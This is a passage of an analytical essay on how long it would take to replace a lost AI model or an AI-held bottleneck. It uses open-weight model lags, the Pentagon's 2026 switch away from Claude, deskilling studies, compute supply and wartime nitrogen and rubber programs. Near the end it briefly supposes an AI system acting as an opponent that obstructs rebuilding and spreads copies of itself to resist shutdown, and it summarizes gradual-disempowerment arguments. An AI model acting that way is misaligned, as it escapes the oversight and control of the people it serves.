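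The lag depends on what the tests cover. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, but in October it put the lag for cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the cybersecurity figure in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). By Raschka's rule, only GPT-5.5 counts, which gives a lag of about six months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

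Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a similar result when it tested two slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed Claude models, also tested GLM-5.3. Its *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding fits the other two.

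These figures may make open-weight models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests probably better predict how a model will do on new work. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools, and none reliably met its standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with those.

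A lag on a benchmark is the gap between the release dates of two existing models, not the time a user needs to switch from one to the other. If every closed model became unavailable tomorrow, a user could download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day and give up roughly three months of progress. How long it would take to replace the old model with Kimi depends on the user's own systems.

The lag is closer to a waiting time when a closed model can do something that no open-weight model can do yet. A user who needed that ability and had lost every closed model with it would have to wait for an open-weight developer to catch up. That could take longer than past lags suggest, because some developers train their models partly on the output of stronger closed ones, and they would lose that source too.

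### Easy switches and crowded suppliers

Changing models can take minutes. When Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to outside programs in October 2026, the programmer Willison tried it with a tool he already used for other companies' models (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). He only had to enter a new web address, an access key and the model's name, because Moonshot's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's. But Willison was asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and nothing else depended on the answer. A bank that used a model to check payments would have to test a new one on thousands of past cases before switching.

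The new supplier also needs enough computers. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity. If a large AI company withdrew its models, its customers would all turn to the remaining suppliers at once, and many would probably have to wait. Open weights help because any company with suitable hardware can run the model. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights within ten days of the launch.

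### The Pentagon drops Claude

The best-documented change of AI supplier so far is the US Department of Defense's move away from Claude in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes. In mid-February, before the final break, a senior official told Axios that the department might end the partnership but would need an "orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

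On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Months from the order |
|---|---|---|
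| Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 0 |
| Pentagon's AI chief says starting the move will take over a month | 17 March | 0.6 |
| Rival models still in testing for classified systems | 8 June | 3.3 |
| Deadline for removing Claude | End of August | 6 |
| Official says about 90 percent has moved | 10 September | 6.5 |
| BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 5 October | 7.2 |

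The department therefore took about seven months and missed its deadline by about five weeks. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) puts it at about two months, which does not fit the article's own dates. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of the BBC's story, confirms that the department moved its intelligence analysis to other models.

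OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI already had competing models, so none of this time went to inventing a substitute. The department missed the deadline because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정. One was Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reports that Maven used many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows that its builders had made with Claude. Models respond differently to the same prompt, so engineers would have had to test each prompt on the new model and often rewrite it.

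The department had also been "solely reliant on one model," which Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, called a mistake. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that Claude was the first model of its kind on classified networks. Rivals therefore had less experience there. In June the department was still testing the alternatives, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

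Some systems moved sooner than others. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that the department had moved all the Maven work "months ago." If "months" means at least two, the department finished moving Maven within about four and a half months of the order. In March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected it to take more than a month just to begin moving the tools then in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

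The department could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, and the military did so in Iran after the ban, according to a CBS News report cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). The seven months therefore show how long a large organization takes to replace a model that is still running. If Anthropic had switched Claude off on 27 February, the staff would have worked more urgently and might have finished sooner, but without the model in the meantime. The department also had a reason to hesitate, because Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. A federal appeals court upheld the ban on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), when the move was almost complete.

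It is hard to tell whether the new models work as well. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the latest ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he was defending his own department's decision. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but that complaint was mainly about GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. GenAI.mil had no access to email and did not let staff build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

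Within days of the ban, the investor Alexander Harstrick said that ten defense companies his firm backed had also stopped using Claude for military work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He didn't say when they would finish, so the example shows only how quickly small firms can start switching.

### Whether people can take over

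If no other model is suitable, people may have to do the work themselves, which is harder if they have lost practice. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the clinics introduced it (795 examinations) and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months afterward (648 examinations).

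That is a drop of about a fifth among experienced doctors in a very short time. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so something else may have changed. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

Two randomized experiments avoid that problem, though they tested learners rather than experts. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on the exam, when the chatbot was taken away. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

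Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. On a quiz afterward, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50 percent, and those who had worked without one averaged 67 percent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. None of the three studies measured how long people would need to catch up after losing the AI.

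Work at some AI companies has changed so much that going back would be difficult. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). In the third quarter, its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If they returned to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 2 percent as much code. The loss of useful work would be smaller than the drop in code, because the value of code does not rise in proportion to its volume.

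Google DeepMind published a more reassuring figure. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The two companies measured different things, so we can't tell from their figures which depends more on AI. An engineer who directs an AI through a change probably still understands the code well enough to repair it by hand, at least for a while. The other 12 percent of changes are more worrying, since there may be nobody who knows how they work.

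### Chips and data centers

A replacement model is of little use without computers to run it on. A user can rent spare capacity in existing data centers if there is any, but building more takes from a few months to several years. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a new data center can be running in two to three years. New power lines typically take four to eight years in rich countries. But Musk's xAI says it set up a data center with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by using an empty factory instead of putting up a new building.

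Chip factories take longer to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) found that those completed between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024. TSMC already knew how to make the chips, much as BASF knew how to make ammonia when it built Leuna. A newcomer would need extra years to learn.

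Existing factories can increase the supply much faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months. If growth had always been that fast and continued, the next nine months would add about as much capacity as there is today. But a country cut off by its suppliers would get little of it. Since 2022, 72 percent of new capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

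Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting computers abroad. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented computers abroad.

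That would matter to users elsewhere, because Moonshot makes the best open-weight model. Suppose each new Moonshot model comes out 64 days behind the closed ones, as K3.1 Pro did, and no other open-weight developer does better. The lag would grow to about eight months before the next model arrived if Moonshot released one every six months, and to about 14 months if it released one every 12. Minor updates or a better model from another company would shorten it. The American alternative, Ergo, was already about six months behind when it came out. The forecast also assumes that Moonshot would lose all its foreign computing power, but the rule allows for licenses.

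### Replacement times compared

The table collects these figures. The benchmark lags measure how long users would have waited for an open-weight model to match a closed one, excluding the time to install the open-weight model.

| What the user depends on | Replacement | Time | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model for a simple task | Another company's model | Minutes | Measured once, without further testing |
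| A model in Maven | Rival closed models | Up to about 4.5 months | Estimated from an official's remark |
| A model in many classified systems | Rival closed models | About 7 months | Measured, with the old model still running |
| The general ability of a closed model | Open-weight model | 2 to 6 months | Measured on benchmarks, at release |
| The cybersecurity ability of a closed model | Open-weight model | 6 to 7 months | Measured on benchmarks, October 2026 |
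| AI for work that people used to do | Retrained staff | Unknown | Studies measured lost skill, not recovery |
| A data center | Conversion of an existing building | About 4 months | Measured, by xAI's account |
| A data center | New building | 2 to 3 years | Estimated |
| A chip factory | New factory | About 1.9 years on average, 3.5 for TSMC in Arizona | Measured |

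## What the wartime timings imply for a bottleneck held by AI

So far, replacing one AI model with another has taken between minutes and about seven months, because a rival model already existed. Nobody has yet had to replace a system that had no rival, or one that ran a large part of a country's industry. The German and American crash programs are better guides to such losses, provided the comparison accounts for what both countries already had when their supplies stopped.

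### Nitrogen and rubber on one timeline

| Stage | Nitrogen (Germany) | Months from cut-off | Rubber (United States) | Months from cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear early warning | Ostwald's article, summer 1903 | About −137 | Eisenhower's report, 1930 | About −144 |
| Process working at full scale | Oppau, September 1913 | −15 | Schkopau, in Germany, summer 1939 | About −33 |
| Experts recommend building | 1 October 1914 | −2 | July 1940 | −21 |
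| Government commits to a large program | Mid-January 1915 | 1 | 12 January 1942 | −3 |
| Cut-off | 8 December 1914 | 0 | April 1942 | 0 |
| First output | May 1915 | 5 | May 1942 (small), February 1943 (first large butadiene plant) | 1, 10 |
| Most of the lost tonnage replaced | September 1916 | 21 | 1944 | About 24 |
| All essential uses covered | Not by November 1918 | Over 47 | Not by August 1945 | Over 40 |

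TIME's wartime article *rubber toward a triumph* gives the date of the first American output. The last row includes fertilizer as an essential use. If it included only explosives, Germany would have finished much sooner. By September 1916 its Haber-Bosch and cyanamide plants were fixing at least two and a half times as much nitrogen as the army had asked for in November 1914, though by then the army wanted far more.

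Germany and the United States both built plants quickly. BASF made its first acid four months after its contract was ready. Workers began building the first American unit for making butadiene from alcohol in April 1942 and started it up less than ten months later. The decision to build took three and a half months in Germany, from Fischer's report to the contract, and 18 months in the United States.

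Learning the process was the slowest stage, and most of that work was done before either cut-off. BASF took 50 months to go from Haber's demonstration in July 1909 to the first output at Oppau. If Germany had started from that demonstration on the day of the Falklands battle and worked at the same pace, Oppau would have opened in February 1919, three months after the armistice. Urgency would have saved some time, but Bosch's team was already working on the gases, the catalyst and the reactors at the same time.

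Synthetic rubber took even longer. IG Farben's predecessors resumed research in 1925, and the company's first full-scale plant reached full production 14 years later. American companies did not have to repeat all of that work, but they had never made butadiene from butylene on a large scale. The three largest petroleum plants did not open until 1944.

The 21 and 24 months in the table are therefore times for scaling up a known process, and can't be used to estimate how long a country would take to invent one.

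### The inference and its premises

The wartime cases can be used to argue that an AI-held bottleneck would probably give whoever controlled it leverage for only a few years. Two industrial countries lost a vital input and replaced most of it in roughly one to three years. An AI-held bottleneck is also a vital input under someone else's control, so on this argument a country that lost access to it would probably replace it within a few years.

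This argument has five premises:

- Germany and the United States really did replace what they had lost.
- Somebody already knows another way to do the work.
- The country can hold out until the replacement is ready.
- Whoever controls the bottleneck cannot stop the rebuilding.
- A few years of leverage is too short to do lasting harm.

Both countries replaced only part of what they had lost. German farms stayed short of nitrogen, and American manufacturers still needed natural rubber for aircraft tires. By the time of the Korean War, the United States owned a large synthetic rubber industry, yet a Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson urged the country to "stockpile and conserve rubber as if our very lives depended upon it," as Field recounts. In 2024 the MITRE Corporation, a research organization, advised the government to consider a national stockpile of natural rubber, because synthetic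 rubber still could not replace it in aircraft and heavy truck tires. Even a partial substitute weakens a bottleneck, though, because the supplier can then threaten only the remaining uses.

In both wars, somebody knew another way to do the work. Similarly, rival models or people can do most of what AI does today. That would change if one system developed an ability that nobody else could reproduce.

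Holding out until substitutes arrived was difficult. Germany had only weeks of nitrate in stock. The American rubber stock was larger, but officials knew they had little margin. In May 1942 Ferdinand Eberstadt, who worked on military procurement, wrote to Baruch that if the stock ran out before synthetic rubber arrived in quantity, he saw "no alternative but to call the whole thing off."

The blockaders could do little to stop the rebuilding. The British and Japanese navies controlled the sea routes, but the new plants were on land. French aircraft bombed Oppau in May 1915, but its output kept growing. A Japanese submarine shelled oil tanks near Santa Barbara, California, in 1942 to little effect. Germany's synthetic oil plants, however, never fully recovered once Allied bombers could reach them repeatedly in 1944.

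The weakest premise is that short-lived leverage does little harm. In 1914 Britain stopped shipments of East Asian rubber to the United States until the Americans agreed not to resell any of it to Germany. The United States was decades away from making a substitute in quantity, but it agreed after two weeks. How long a bottleneck could last matters less if the other side gives in early, and the harm can be permanent if the concession is hard to reverse, such as a change in who commands an army.

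### Why an AI-held bottleneck might end sooner

Software is much easier to copy than a chemical plant. BASF needed 344 days to get ammonia from its second plant, although its engineers had already built and run the first. Anyone who has a model's weights can start another copy as soon as a suitable computer is free. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, gives this ease of copying as a reason companies will prefer AI to employees. A person needs years of training to become an expert, and nobody can copy that expertise directly. Easy copying would also help a country replacing a lost AI system, because raising output would take little more than adding computers.

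A country cannot copy weights it does not have, and the developer of a closed model can keep them secret, as BASF did with the operating details of its ammonia process.

Rival models also make a lost model faster to replace, and the best open-weight ones are only months behind the leading models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a user who loses one supplier can usually switch to another. But rivals are less useful if they all become unavailable together. A government could order every AI company on its territory to stop serving a foreign country, and models from different companies may run in the same data centers. Three American models therefore count as only one substitute for a country worried about losing access to American AI.

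People may also remember how to do the work. Germany in 1914 had no large domestic nitrate industry to reopen, whereas an insurer that automated its claims two years ago can probably find many of the people who used to handle them. This advantage fades as those people retire, forget or take other jobs, and as the number of claims grows beyond what a staff of the old size could handle.

Finally, engineers can use other AI systems to build the replacement, though how much this helps depends on the task. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Replacing a familiar service is mostly checkable work, because engineers can compare the new system's answers with records of the old one's, so AI should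 speed it up a great deal. AI would help less if the lost system had done something nobody else understood.

Better engineering also cannot remove every delay. Kapoor and colleagues point to medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A new system for controlling aircraft or dispensing drugs might be ready long before regulators would approve it.

### Why it might last longer

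An AI system might do something that no human expert or other system can do. Engineers trying to replace it would have no working process to copy, so they would have to go through the learning stage that Germany and the United States had mostly skipped. But they would know that the task was possible, and the lost system's past work might contain clues about how to do it.

The history of ammonia suggests that knowing a process works is useful but not sufficient. British chemists knew that the Haber-Bosch process worked, but Britain had no plant in production until years after the war. Travis concludes that nobody elsewhere could match the German achievement. Britain was in less of a hurry because Chilean nitrate kept arriving, so an urgent program would probably have been faster.

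Lost skills are another reason for delay. The few studies available suggest that people may do worse without AI after relying on it for only a few months. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could begin even earlier, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they stop training for it and employers stop funding the training, even if AI cannot do the task yet. A country could therefore run short of experts sooner than its current use of AI would suggest. Organizations can prevent this by keeping a small group of people in practice, but competitors that do not will have lower costs.

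A service is also hard to stockpile. The United States could store rubber in warehouses, but a railway can't store next month's train schedules because they depend on which trains are available then. With no stock, the reserve time in the formula is zero unless the remaining supply covers essential use.

Some services have ways around this. If the work can wait, a tolerable backlog serves the same purpose as a stockpile. If the AI makes a physical product, that product can be stored. A customer could also insist that a third party hold a copy of the model, ready to run if the supplier withdraws. Unlike a stockpile of rubber, the copy would not be depleted by use. But it would still need computers to run on, and it would not help a customer who no longer trusted the model.

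Engineers might need the lost AI system to build its replacement. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes how AI is becoming essential to managing the American power grid and protecting communications networks, while the data centers that run AI need power, water and telecommunications. If losing the grid's AI caused a power cut, operators might also lose the computers that would run its replacement.

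Harrison found that the supply systems of blockaded countries behaved like "self-repairing networks, not brittle chains," because other goods flowed in to replace the missing ones. Managers, merchants and officials arranged these substitutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand more supply-chain decisions to AI. If one system made most of those decisions, losing it would remove both a vital service and the usual means of finding a replacement.

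A country can escape this circle by starting small. A few engineers, or an older model on separate computers, could restore enough to build the rest, but only if someone has kept them available.

An opponent might also be able to obstruct the rebuilding. A navy could not reach inside a factory, but an opponent with access to the builders' computers could corrupt their code or steal their plans. How serious this is depends on who the opponent is. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species and compares it to electricity and the internet. On that view, the opponent would be a company or a government using ordinary means such as lawsuits, export controls and hacking. If the AI system itself were the opponent, it could interfere only while it was running,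 so people could try to find and shut down the computers it was using. That might be very difficult if it had spread copies of itself widely.

### If the AI never stops working

Kulveit and colleagues worry less about withdrawal than about people losing their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, which they think could happen even if no AI system ever turned against them. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labor, taxes and cooperation. They expect this need to shrink as companies and states that replace people with AI outcompete those that do not.

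In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people now have leverage over those in power because they can refuse to work. Once AI does the work, he argues, people lose this leverage and the AIs gain it. He thinks the point of no return could come within a few years.

Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss how long it would take to replace a withdrawn AI system, so applying their argument to substitution extends it. Applied this way, it suggests that the wartime comparison may leave out the most important case, in which AI keeps working while people gradually lose influence. Both crash programs got most of their urgency from a visible emergency, and Jones cancelled the first American plan because there wasn't one. If people lose influence gradually, there may never be a cut-off to prompt a crash program.

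Growing dependence would also make a later withdrawal more harmful. Suppose a power company could run its grid by hand for 12 months and install a new control system in six. If each further year of relying on AI cuts two months from the time it can run the grid by hand and adds one month to the installation, both will be eight months after two years. After that, the company could not run the grid by hand for long enough to install a replacement, although it never decided to take that risk. Pendleton and colleagues, writing about infrastructure, similarly expect AI to displace human labor and leave people fewer chances to step in. They want safeguards in place before reversing course becomes too expensive.

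Kapoor and colleagues are more confident that society can adapt. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to make it central. Their essay sets out a research agenda for a new organization and does not discuss replacing withdrawn systems, so applying their argument to that problem is also an extension.

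If organizations adopt AI slowly, they also come to depend on it slowly, which gives them more time to preserve alternatives. But slow organizations also take longer to replace what they lose, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude suggests.

### Three scenarios

The following three cases use invented numbers to compare reserve time with replacement time.

The first is a replaceable software service. An insurer uses a closed model to settle claims. It has to settle 6,000 a month, its staff can settle 4,000 by hand, and it can tolerate a backlog of 12,000. When the supplier withdraws the model, the backlog grows by 2,000 a month, so the reserve time is six months. If the insurer can install and test a rival model in four months, the backlog peaks at 8,000. If it takes seven months, as long as the Pentagon did, the backlog reaches 14,000, which is 2,000 over the limit. Borrowing enough staff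 to settle another 1,000 claims a month would double the reserve time to 12 months, long enough to cover the seven-month replacement.

The second is an ability that only one system has. Suppose a closed model can repair software flaws that defeat human experts and every other model. Each month brings 50 new flaws of this kind. Operators can protect themselves from 30 by disconnecting the affected machines, and they can tolerate 200 unprotected flaws before the damage becomes unacceptable. The reserve time is 200 ÷ 20, or ten months. The replacement time depends on how far behind the rivals are:

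**replacement time = remaining wait for a rival + switching time**

The remaining wait for a rival model is the rivals' total lag minus the time since the ability first appeared, or zero if they have already caught up. Suppose rivals are seven months behind and switching takes four months. If the developer withdraws its model three months after release, users wait four months for a rival and need another four to switch, eight in all. If the developer withdraws it after a year, a rival already exists, and users need only the four months to switch.

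A short lead therefore gives the developer little leverage, because rivals may catch up before many users depend on the new ability. A long lead is much more dangerous. If rivals are 24 months behind and the developer withdraws the model after a year, replacing it takes 16 months, six more than the users have. It could take even longer if the rivals had been learning from the withdrawn model's output.

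In the third case, one AI system runs a country's newest fertilizer plants, which have no controls that people can use. The country needs 70,000 tons of fertilizer a month. Older plants and imports provide 30,000, which leaves a shortfall of 40,000 tons a month without the AI-run plants. The 240,000 tons in storage cover that shortfall for six months. Engineers also need six months to design new controls, so the stock runs out just as the first refitted plant starts. They refit the plants one by one, and the plants' combined output climbs steadily from zero at month 6 to 40,000 tons a month at month 18.

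If the country rations the material and reduces its essential use to 50,000 tons, the shortfall is 20,000 tons and the reserve time is 12 months. The refitted plants also reach the required output at month 12, six months earlier than without rationing, because they have less to replace. Their output before then saves some of the stock, so the country still has 60,000 tons in storage at month 12. But if an opponent delays the refitting by a year, the stock runs out at month 12, before any plant has restarted.

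| Scenario | Reserve time | Replacement time | Does the country or company hold out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims service, quick switch | 6 months | 4 months | Yes |
| Claims service, slow switch | 6 months | 7 months | No |
| Unique ability, rivals 7 months behind, withdrawn after 3 | 10 months | 8 months | Yes |
| Unique ability, rivals 24 months behind, withdrawn after 12 | 10 months | 16 months | No |
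| Factories, no rationing | 6 months | 18 months | No |
| Factories, rationing | 12 months | 12 months | Yes |
| Factories, rationing and a year's obstruction | 12 months | 24 months | No |

Every replacement time in the table is two years or less, so all of these bottlenecks are temporary by the wartime standard. The wartime record can make a permanent bottleneck seem unlikely, but a temporary one is still dangerous when it outlasts the reserve, as it does in four of the seven rows.

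### The problem of choosing successful cases

Nitrogen and rubber are well known because the substitutes worked, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose ten countries each lose a vital material. Four replace it within two years, and the other six still have no substitute after five. A historian who studied only those four would conclude that replacement takes two years at most, even though most of the ten countries waited more than five.

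Other efforts in the same period failed. Methyl rubber never came close to meeting Germany's needs in the First World War. Henry Ford began planting rubber trees in Brazil in 1928, but leaf blight attacked them, and his company gave up in 1945 after losing about $20 million. During the Second World War, Heinrich Himmler used forced labor in occupied territory to grow a Russian dandelion that contains rubber, with very little success, according to Field.

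Those were failures of particular projects. Germany and the United States succeeded overall partly because each tried several routes at once. Germany had coke ovens, cyanamide and the Haber-Bosch process, and the United States made butadiene from both alcohol and petroleum. Their overall success therefore makes any single project look more likely to succeed than it was. A country planning to rely on one backup AI system would be taking a bigger risk than these two successes suggest. Sometimes every route failed, as when Germany ran short of oil in 1944.

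The record is also biased in the other direction, because few people write histories of shortages that ended easily. Forecasters often expected a cut-off to be disastrous. Harrison cites the Russian banker Ivan Bloch, who calculated in 1899 that England would run out of food after three months of war, but Britain got through more than four years.

A fairer test would use a list of materials drawn up before the outcome was known, such as the 14 strategic materials that the US Army and Navy Munitions Board named in 1940. The list included rubber, tin, tungsten, silk, quinine for treating malaria, and a Philippine fiber that the Navy needed for mooring cables. Field reports that the war disrupted supplies of several of them, but he judges that no other material had so few alternative sources or substitutes as rubber. If he is right, most of the others should have taken less time to replace or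 done less damage. The rubber program would then be a pessimistic guide to American shortages in that war, even though it is an optimistic guide to synthetic rubber projects.
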